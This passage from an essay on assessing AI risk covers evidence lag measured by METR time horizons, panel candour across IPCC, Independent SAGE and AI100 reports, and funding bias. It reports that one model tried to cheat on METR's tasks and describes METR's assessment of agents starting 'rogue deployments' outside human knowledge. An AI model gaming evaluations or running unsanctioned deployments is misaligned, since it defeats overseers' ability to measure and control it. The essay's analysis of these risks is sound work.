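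First the scientists choose an event, usually one that has done serious harm, and define it by area, duration and a measure such as the highest daily temperature. They then fit a statistical distribution to past extremes, allowing it to shift as the world warms. From this they estimate *p*₁, the chance of such an event in today's climate, and *p*₀, the chance in a climate without human-caused warming. The ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ shows how much more likely the event has become. The scientists repeat the comparison with climate models, discard models that reproduce the local weather badly, and combine the remaining results with the observations. They also study why people were vulnerable, since the same rainfall can kill hundreds in one place and nobody in another.

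In late June 2021 a heatwave struck western Canada and the United States, and the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C on the 29th. World Weather Attribution published its analysis eight days later, on 7 July. It concluded that without climate change the heat would have been virtually impossible, and that an event now expected once in 1,000 years would have been at least 150 times rarer. A journal published the peer-reviewed version seventeen months later, in December 2022, with the same headline figures.

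The heatwave also exposed a weakness in the method. The temperatures were so far outside the historical record that the scientists could not say with confidence how rare the event was. A method settled in advance is less reliable for events unlike earlier ones, and those are the events people most want answers about.

The group gives up other things for speed. No journal reviews an individual study before the group releases it, so newspapers may report an error in the data before a reviewer can catch it. The studies taken together are also a poor guide to extreme weather as a whole, because the group selects events for their severity. And the group answers only one kind of question, so it could not have written the Global Energy Assessment in a week.

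An AI panel could use a similar approach for incidents. Before one happened, it would need to agree on what counts as an incident, what records to ask for and how to judge whether a safeguard failed, and have other researchers criticise the procedure. Getting the data would be the harder part, because AI companies keep most records of their models' behaviour to themselves, whereas weather services publish temperatures every day.

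### How old the evidence gets

Time to publication is only part of the problem, because people go on using a report until the next one appears. Suppose the evidence in a report stops *L* months before publication and the next report comes *T* months after it. On publication day the newest evidence is *L* months old. Just before the next report, it is *L* + *T* months old. If people consult the report evenly throughout that period, the average evidence lag is

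*L* + *T*/2.

For the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, *L* was about two months, and *T* is twelve if the next edition arrives a year later. The average lag is then 8 months and the maximum is 14. Halving *L* would shorten both by one month, whereas publishing every six months would shorten the average by three and the maximum by six. Bengio's team in effect published more often in 2025 by issuing two key updates, at least for the topics they covered.

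How much eight months matters depends on how quickly AI capabilities grow. The most widely used measure of that growth is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an AI agent should complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. The AI's own working time is different, since an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do.

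METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks under timed conditions, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. As METR (2026) explained in a note on its statistics, it fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

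*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a much shorter 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

According to Metavert, METR's data file in October 2026 showed the 50% horizon doubling every 129 days, or about 4.2 months, since 2023. If *d* is this doubling time, the length of task that AI can handle grows by a factor of 2^(lag/*d*) while a report's evidence ages. The table applies this formula to three publication schedules, each with an *L* of two months.

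| Time between reports | Average lag | Maximum lag | Growth over average lag | Growth over maximum lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 8 months | 2.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 months | 14 months | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 5 years | 32 months | 62 months | About 190 times | About 25,000 times |

These figures slightly understate how much growth readers miss under the slower schedules. Because growth is exponential, the extra growth missed by readers who arrive late in the year is more than the growth early readers avoid missing. With a yearly report, readers miss growth of 4.3 times on average. Two months is also a short *L* for a five-year cycle, since the IPCC's 2021 report came out about six months after its last evidence.

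The 25,000-fold increase is not a forecast. It would turn a 12-hour task into one that takes a person well over a century of full-time work, and there is no reason to expect the trend to hold that long or the measure to be meaningful for tasks of that length. But a five-year cycle would clearly be useless for tracking AI capabilities, even if they grew much more slowly. It might still suit questions whose answers change more slowly, such as how well institutions have adapted.

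METR's estimates provide a rough check on the yearly figure. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, METR's current estimates are 66 minutes for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On that reading, the published figure was about six times too low within two or three months. Some of that gap comes from METR's revisions to its estimates, so the comparison overstates how fast the models improved.

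### How far to trust the doubling time

Estimated growth depends heavily on the starting date. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over the 14-month maximum lag, those rates imply growth by factors of about 4.5, 10 and 28. A panel could reasonably choose any of the three periods, though the estimate since 2024 is based on the fewest models.

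METR issued several warnings about the measurements during 2026. The most basic is that it has too few long tasks. Since May it has described any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Human times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR expanded its collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7.

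Cheating causes even larger errors. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat on a number of tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

Most of these problems affect individual models' horizons more than the growth rate, which the lag calculation uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to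 stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

Even a correct doubling time is only a rough measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long each task takes humans with how difficult AI models found it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A year-old report might miss a tenfold increase in the length of tasks that models can complete, but this does not mean the models have become ten times more capable.

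The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can usually check. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone assessing whether AI could take over AI research would need to consider this kind of judgement as well as the length of coding tasks, and there is no comparable doubling time for it.

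The evidence can also be out of date before a panel begins writing. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it does not test all of them. It added no new time horizons to its public page between 8 May and early October 2026, while companies released several stronger models. METR published separate reports on some of these models, but a panel that updated its findings every week that summer would still have had the same time-horizon chart.

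## Are independent panels more candid?

Among the main reports on AI risk from 2026, the independent ones are not consistently blunter than the government-backed ones. People who want an independent AI panel often argue that governments water down scientists' findings, and governments have removed inconvenient material from IPCC summaries, most famously in 2014. But scientists also soften their own conclusions without government involvement, and a panel that picks its own members can overstate a danger as well as understate it.

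### The case against governments

A government that must approve a summary may have reason to resist a finding that might weaken its position in treaty talks or embarrass it at home. Authors know that one determined country can hold up a sentence, so they may leave out a claim they expect to lose, and no record of the session would show the omission.

Katharine Mach and colleagues tested part of this argument in *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016) by comparing successive drafts of IPCC summaries. The summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53% in recent reports. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, most changes came before the approval session, and they mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. However, politically sensitive passages shrank when delegates could not agree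 on them. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired an IPCC working group. A longer text is also not always more candid, since qualifications take up space too. Still, the result suggests that governments cut selectively.

### What governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on limiting climate change. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income and showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China, had risen quickly and nearly caught up with those of rich countries. The UN's 1992 climate treaty instead divides countries into developed countries, which must take the lead in cutting emissions, and all others. Several developing countries feared that a new grouping would support demands for them to do more under the next agreement, due in Paris the following year. Delegates could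 not agree on an alternative, so they removed the figures and the accompanying text.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described a similar experience in an open letter to the IPCC's leaders that month. Delegates approved the summary's section on that subject only after cutting everything that made any government uncomfortable, almost three-quarters of the text. Stavins did not accuse them of bad faith. Many of them also represented their countries in the climate negotiations, so it was their job to protect their countries' interests.

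Other authors gave conflicting accounts in *Science* that July. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss and argued that policymakers need better ways of grouping countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha were less willing to call what happened political interference with science. Sorting countries by income affects who appears responsible for acting, even though it may look neutral, and they thought authors should have paid more attention to this.

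Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx defended the approval process because it commits governments to the text. The deleted figures remained in the longer technical summary and the chapters. The summary that governments approved still included the worrying finding that emissions had grown faster between 2000 and 2010 than in the three decades before.

An independent panel would have kept the figures, which would have helped a minister who reads only the summary. But delegates were objecting to comparisons between countries, and they let through the findings about the climate and total emissions. The equivalent for AI might be a ranking of countries by how well they control their AI companies. Neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the UN panel lets governments delete such a ranking, and the only dissent in Bengio's interim report, from Ireland's nominee,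 led to no deletions. The best evidence that governments dilute findings therefore comes from a procedure that no AI panel uses.

### Scientists who avoid drama

Climate scientists have softened their findings even without government involvement, according to Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013). They compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes and overestimated fewer, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Sea level, for example, rose about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's central projection had been under 2 millimetres.

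Brysse and colleagues explain the underestimates by arguing that scientists value restraint, scepticism and lack of emotion, and so demand stronger proof of a dramatic result than of a dull one. A scientist also risks more by raising a false alarm than by missing a real danger that everybody else missed too. But the study relied on a small number of cases, and most of them concern bodies that report to governments, so scientists may have been anticipating political objections. Many of the underestimates, however, came from the physical science chapters, where governments have least control over the wording.

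Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues had described a related problem in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). The IPCC's report of that year projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the 2090s. This range left out any future speeding up of the ice flowing from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time could not represent it and the authors did not think they knew enough to give a number. They disclosed the omission, but a reader could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The upper end of the range in the previous report, in 2001, had been 88 centimetres, so the danger seemed to have shrunk just as scientists were becoming less sure about the ice. The 2013 report included an allowance for faster flow, and the top of the range went back up to 82 centimetres. (Oppenheimer also worked on the 2013 study with Brysse, so the two papers are not entirely separate witnesses.)

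### How a consensus loses the extremes

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Eight of them put it at 1% and two at 30%. The median is 1%, and a statement that all ten could sign would probably call the catastrophe unlikely. But the average is 6.8%. The average is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage. The government would benefit even more from knowing that two of the ten were very worried, and why.

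The same thing happens to ranges. If each expert *i* has a central estimate *μ*ᵢ and an uncertainty *σ*ᵢ, and all of them deserve equal weight, the variance of their combined view is

*σ*² = average of *σ*ᵢ² + variance of *μ*ᵢ.

The second term comes from disagreement between the experts. Suppose each expert is uncertain by 10 centimetres about sea-level rise, and their central estimates differ with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. The combined uncertainty is about 18 centimetres. If the panel negotiates a central estimate and attaches a typical expert's uncertainty to it, it will report 10 centimetres, and its range will exclude outcomes that several members consider quite possible.

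Vetoes reduce candor more in a large panel. If every member must accept a claim, and each independently has a 95% chance of accepting it, the claim survives 54% of the time in a panel of 12 and 13% of the time in a panel of 40. These figures are too pessimistic because real members persuade each other and compromise on wording, but the compromise often makes the claim vaguer.

Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted assessments to give more attention to the extreme possibilities that a consensus leaves out, including by asking experts for their individual judgements. None of this requires a government. A panel that reports every member's view will sometimes publicise a bad one, but when a risk might be catastrophic, that is probably better than reporting a median that hides the risk.

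### Independent SAGE

In early 2020 the UK government took advice on the COVID-19 pandemic from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), but did not at first publish the group's minutes or a list of its members. David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, responded by setting up a rival group of scientists called Independent SAGE. It broadcast its first meeting on 4 May 2020, the same day that the government published the names of most of SAGE's members.

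The official group advised ministers on the likely effects of different measures and left the choice to them, while Independent SAGE published recommendations. In May it argued that 1 June was too early to reopen schools in England, and in July it called for a "zero COVID" policy of trying to eliminate the virus from the UK instead of keeping it at a manageable level. It also held weekly briefings where journalists and members of the public could question the scientists.

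Critics, some of them scientists, complained that the group mixed science with advocacy. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but whether that is worth the lost education is a political judgement. Viewers could easily miss when a speaker moved from scientific estimates to political judgements, or confuse the group with the official body because of its name. King had also recruited scientists to a group whose purpose was to challenge the government, and people who thought ministers were already doing too much had little reason to join.

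The official scientists could be just as blunt. On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised ministers to consider a short national lockdown immediately. Ministers decided against it, and the public did not see the advice until 12 October. Independent SAGE's clearest advantage was therefore that it published its advice straight away. Its members' values influenced its calls for stricter policies as much as their freedom did.

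### AI100's three reports

AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study, shows how academics have written about AI risk over a longer period with no government involved. According to AI100, it grew out of a study that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz organised in 2008 and 2009, whose questions were too large to settle at once. Horvitz, then a laboratory director at Microsoft Research, endowed the project with his wife, Mary, GeekWire reported. A standing committee of experts runs it, and every five years the committee frames the questions and recruits a new panel to answer them.

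The first panel had 17 members and looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city up to 2030, including transport, healthcare and policing. In the panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, and that they did not expect anybody to do so soon. Grosz and Stone (2018) later explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the panel hoped the report would start conversations about how society should shape AI.

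The website gotcha! reprinted comments from two prominent researchers outside the panel who thought the report too relaxed. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risks, thought the panel might have dismissed the danger of unforeseen advances too quickly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that the threat was not imminent but questioned whether the report was too rosy. Russell's agreement suggests that the panel was giving its honest opinion, though that opinion could still turn out to be wrong about future advances.

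The second panel wrote one sentence about loss of control. AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) says the implications of losing meaningful control over AI systems "become more concerning" as those systems grow more capable. The next sentence mentions research on making AI less dependent on explicit goals that people can easily get wrong, and cites Russell's research centre. The panel then turned to what it called "subtler dangers at present", with four sections on excessive faith in technology, statistical methods in the justice system, disinformation and medical discrimination.

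The standing committee had pointed the panel in this direction. Its members wanted to know how AI affects people's everyday lives, and the two workshops they paid for beforehand were about predicting human behaviour and caring for people. In the acknowledgements of AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the panel also thanked them for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices", and their chair for finding ways round the members' frequent differences of opinion. This was probably ordinary, helpful editing, but university projects negotiate over wording too, and the public cannot see those negotiations as easily as the IPCC's drafts and comments.

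ActuIA reported that Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the first panel, praised the second report for avoiding sensationalism. His praise shows that scientists' colleagues reward them for restraint.

The third report came out on 10 November 2026, from a panel of 12 led by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces its key findings in full. One is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". This is very different from the 2016 report, though in the same sentence the panel also calls for more attention to existing ethical concerns. Another finding is that few people had predicted where AI would be by now. The event page for Wooldridge's talk at Stanford, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), asks why "the field's own insiders" underestimated how far AI would get by using more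 data and computing power. In its preface to the 2021 report, the standing committee had described the insiders' perspective as one of the project's two distinctive features.

The third panel was much blunter about politics and money. It wrote that the public has had little say in how companies develop AI, and that AI has become "a transformative force in active conflicts". The UN panel could not have made the point about conflicts, because governments excluded military AI from its mandate. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says Wooldridge's panel also judged that AI "is not yet paying its way". Because they were independent, these academics could choose their subjects, which may matter more than being free to choose their wording. Such panels do not always use that freedom, however, and AI100's first report did not cover military AI.

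### How four reports describe the same danger

Four texts from 2026 can be compared directly. Two are government-backed: the second edition of Bengio's report, from February, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, from July. The third is AI100's November report. The fourth is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit. METR assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", by which it means a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. This is one way a loss of control could begin.

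| Text | Who chose the writers | On loss of control | On the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A chair appointed by the UK | Current systems cannot yet cause it in full, but are improving in relevant ways | Rapid, and largely in line with the previous edition |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The UN Secretary-General and General Assembly | Safeguards cannot keep pace, and clear evidence may come too late | Capabilities are growing faster than safeguards |
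| AI100's third report | Stanford's standing committee | Risks that once seemed like science fiction are emerging | "Unprecedented", but the usual method of progress faces limits |
| METR | METR itself | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust | Expects rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months |

METR's wording on loss of control is the most useful because it covers particular systems in a particular month, and someone with the same evidence could show that it was wrong. But it isn't more alarming than Bengio's report, since both conclude that the systems of early 2026 fell short of the worst case. METR could be more precise because it had access that independence alone would not have given it. The companies let it use their best internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

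AI100's wording is the vaguest of the four. Its finding doesn't specify which risks have emerged or how serious they are. The government-appointed UN panel worded its central warning more urgently. In September it published a brief arguing that the main risk factors for loss of control had come together during the year. Bengio's report is less urgent but says more about disagreement. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report notes that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about. This partly provides what Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted, although it gives no numbers.

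The reports seem to disagree about the pace of progress, but both can be right because they look back over different periods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, found that developments had largely followed the rapid course its writers had described a year earlier. Wooldridge's panel thought that the past five years had surprised almost everyone and that the next five might do the same. Progress that looked astonishing from 2021 was easier to foresee from January 2025, and a panel that reports every five years will be surprised more often than one that reports every year.

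AI100's independent academics also gave more weight to obstacles, although they published nine months after Bengio's report. They wrote that the strategy of using ever more data and computing power was running into shortages of both, and they expected companies to rely more on better algorithms and on giving models longer to reason. Bengio's report described companies as already giving models longer to reason while still investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

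The reports differ in timing and scope, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of independence. METR's evidence is from before the summer's incident at Hugging Face, and AI100's report came out after it. METR examined a handful of systems, whereas the UN panel also had to cover farming and culture. But the two government-backed reports are not clearly milder than the other two, which we would expect them to be if governments were suppressing frank statements about AI risk.

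METR has also been unusually open about its restraint. The companies could redact confidential information, and METR relies on good relations with them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The IPCC's comparisons between countries were similarly cut in Berlin in 2014. In both cases the assessors needed the cooperation of the parties they would have been comparing. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that the omissions changed them, but its report does not identify which company is the most careless.

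### Who joins, and what individuals say alone

Individuals, who don't need dozens of colleagues to accept their wording, have made much blunter statements than any of the four reports. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Speaking for himself on the day his report came out, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

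A self-selected panel's report could reflect Christiano's views if he chose the members, but it could equally resemble AI100's 2016 report, whose 17 authors did not include Tegmark or Russell. A small panel of like-minded members has to compromise less, so its report will be clearer, but that clarity is little evidence of how many other experts would agree. Panels nominated by governments are more mixed, but their reports are vaguer.

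Surveys avoid some of this, because respondents don't have to agree on wording. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The results, in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, are starker than anything in the four reports. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continued.

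That number is hard to interpret. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the total, but the experts may also have used "catastrophic" broadly or estimated each risk without considering the combined total. People who worry about AI are probably also more likely to answer a long questionnaire about its dangers. The same doubt applies to a survey of AI researchers that Sandle (2026) described in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Even so, a panel that published its members' separate estimates alongside its agreed text would let readers see how much the agreement had left out.

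## Do funders shape what independent panels find?

Funders can influence an expert panel without seeing a draft of its report. Researchers have studied the problem most in medicine, where work paid for by a manufacturer favours its product noticeably more often than other work does. The evidence on expert panels is similar but weaker. In the best-documented case, an industry had more visible influence over a panel's question and membership than over what the panel wrote.

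A donor's simplest power is to choose the question. A foundation that pays for a study of AI and biological weapons, but not one on AI and jobs, influences what gets studied without changing any findings. The choice of panel members also matters, because a funder who knows the field can often predict a report from their names. Members may avoid a conclusion that could upset a donor whose grant is up for renewal, even if the donor would never have complained. Readers can't allow for any of these influences if nobody discloses who paid.

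Funders can influence what a panel finds or which questions it studies, and these problems need different remedies. Another team can catch a biased result by repeating the analysis, but that doesn't help when a study was never done because no one funded it. A series of accurate reports can still mislead if they cover only the dangers that one donor worries about.

### Evidence from drug and device studies

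The best figures come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the evidence on medical questions. The review gathered 75 papers, each comparing studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

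The review's results are given as risk ratios, which here means the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry-sponsored studies did.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
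|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The figure for harms is too imprecise to be much use.

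Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Careless methods therefore do not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the industry introduces a bias that the standard checks miss. A company might, for example, test its drug against too low a dose of a rival drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

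Companies may also get more favorable results because they pay for large trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. They would then be influencing which trials are run, but not distorting the findings. However, this would not explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

More recent figures suggest that the share of industry money matters too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 influential trials, all with some industry funding. Results were favourable in 92% of the trials that only industry paid for and 80% of those with mixed funding. The reasons could again be innocent, since companies may seek partners for their riskier ideas.

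Unlike a drug trial, a panel on AI risk would read other people's studies instead of running its own, and many of its donors would have nothing to sell. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines*, by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, is a closer comparison because it covers guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were more likely to recommend the drug or device in question (combined risk ratio 1.26, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44).

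For guidelines alone the ratio was also 1.26, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives an interval of 0.93 to 1.69, which includes 1, or no effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues also warn about confounding. A doctor who sincerely believes in a drug is more likely both to recommend it and to get consulting work from its maker, so the opinion may have led to the payment.

One study examined a conflict of interest unrelated to company money. Among 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist as an author were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, though the confidence interval for that ratio is very wide (0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists carry out the screening, and AI safety researchers are in a similar position when they judge whether the world needs more AI safety research, whoever pays them.

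### The Sacklers and the National Academies

The US National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, accepted roughly $19 million from members of the Sackler family between 2000 and 2017, according to The New York Times' *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises on Opioid Policy* (2023). Most of it came from a branch of the family that owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. During the same period, the Academies published two major reports on pain and opioids.

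The first, in 2011, estimated that about 100 million American adults, or 42%, were in chronic pain. Purdue's lawyers cited the number to a Senate inquiry, and in 2014 the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it to explain why the agency had approved a potent new opioid. Later government estimates ranged from 7% to 21% of Americans, depending on how severe the pain had to be to count.

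Industry influence began before the panel existed. A Purdue lobbyist had co-founded the Pain Care Forum, which pushed for a law requiring the Academies to report on pain as a public health problem. Congress passed such a law in 2010. Soon afterwards, the lobbyist convened the forum to discuss meetings with the Academies' Institute of Medicine and "membership on I.O.M. Committee". Nine of the 19 panel members had ties to drug companies, according to Milwaukee Journal Sentinel reporting cited by The Progressive. One ran a non-profit that received $934,770 from Purdue that year. Its former chief executive responded to questions with an article stating that donors did not dictate the non-profit's work.

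The Academies deny that the donations affected their advice. The National Academy of Medicine (2023) says the money paid for prizes, lectures and scientific meetings, and never for a study of opioids. The National Institutes of Health, a government agency, paid for the entire 2011 report. Two health economists calculated the 100 million figure from a government survey, and an earlier international study had put the American rate at 43%. The broad definition of chronic pain could therefore explain the high number without any donor influence.

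The second report is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the Sacklers bought favourable findings. Their largest gift, $10 million, came in 2015. The following year the FDA asked the Academies for a new panel on opioids, and Senator Ron Wyden complained that some proposed members had undisclosed ties to manufacturers. The Academies replaced four of them. The panel's 2017 report called for a "fundamental shift" in how the country prescribed opioids and was widely respected. Two members told The New York Times that they had not known about the Sackler gifts, and one said he had felt no pressure from anyone at the Academies.

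There is no evidence that the donations changed a finding. The case does show that an industry can help get a question put to a panel, and that people with ties to the industry can end up answering it, even when taxpayers fund the study. It also shows that undisclosed money can damage trust. After the story broke, more than 75 of the Academies' members, including eight Nobel laureates, demanded to know how the institution vetted its panels, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Members press National Academies on Sackler donations*. The Academies pointed out that they had listed the gifts in their annual treasurer's reports, though few readers of a report on opioids were likely to see those.

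### Berkeley Earth and the Koch foundation

The physicist Richard Muller once doubted the evidence for global warming, and he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth, a research group, to check it. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation gave the project $150,000, the largest of the foundation gifts in its first phase, according to a donor list that a blog reproduced in *Financial Support* (2012). Charles Koch made his fortune in oil, and the foundation had supported efforts to oppose mainstream climate science.

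Muller's team tested sceptics' objections. Earlier groups had used fewer than 20% of the available weather stations, so the team used almost all of them. It also analysed rural stations alone, in case growing cities had warmed the thermometers, and analysed good and poor stations separately. The warming remained in every analysis. In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, Muller (2012) announced that the land had warmed by two and a half degrees Fahrenheit in 250 years and that humans were "almost entirely the cause". The team put its data and code online.

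The Koch foundation replied that its grants promote independent research and that recipients "hold full control over their findings", according to Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change*. Prominent sceptics, some of them Muller's former collaborators, rejected the results. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the group's first four papers, declined to join the paper on causes because she thought its analysis was far too simple. Muller conceded that the close match between temperature and carbon dioxide did not prove that one caused the other.

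Berkeley Earth shows that donors don't always get the answer they would like. But one case is weak evidence about the average, and people remember this one because the outcome was so surprising. The Cochrane figures are consistent with many industry-sponsored studies disappointing their sponsors.

The project also had unusual advantages. According to Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support*, all but two of its donors gave unrestricted grants. Its donors have included a fund that Bill Gates created, a natural gas industry foundation and the US Department of Energy, whose interests barely overlap. Two other donor foundations are anonymous. Most importantly, any competent team could repeat the calculation. Even so, the project's sceptical starting point affected its agenda. The climate scientist Michael Mann remarked that Muller had confirmed what scientists had known for nearly two decades.

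Other teams can calculate whether the land has warmed. Estimates of how many people live with chronic pain depend much more on which cases researchers choose to count. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe are more like the pain estimates, and there is less data for them, so a panel on AI risk could not count on other researchers to expose a biased conclusion.

### A panel that refuses company money

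The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) tries to avoid industry influence by refusing money from technology companies, which own most of the data in its field and have paid for much of the research. Charitable foundations provide most of its funds. Philip Howard of Oxford University and Sheldon Himelfarb, who ran an American peace-building charity, launched it in 2023 to do for online information roughly what the IPCC does for climate. It is registered in Switzerland, away from the governments and companies it discusses most often.

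The panel publishes a list of its funders. Everyone who writes or reviews one of its reports must declare their interests, and staff check these declarations at several stages of the work. Including reviewers is sensible because they too can persuade a panel to drop a finding.

The IPIE has also studied AI, with one group examining how outsiders can audit AI systems. Another counted uses of generative AI in the competitive national elections of 2024 and found them in about 80% of the countries that held one. Neither subject is close to loss of control or AI-designed weapons. The choice of subjects may reflect the panel's remit, but foundations that care about democracy are also more likely to pay for work on elections. Refusing company money protects the results from company influence, but the remaining donors still have some control over what the panel studies.

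### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The clearest funding dispute in AI assessment concerned a mathematics test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models of the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

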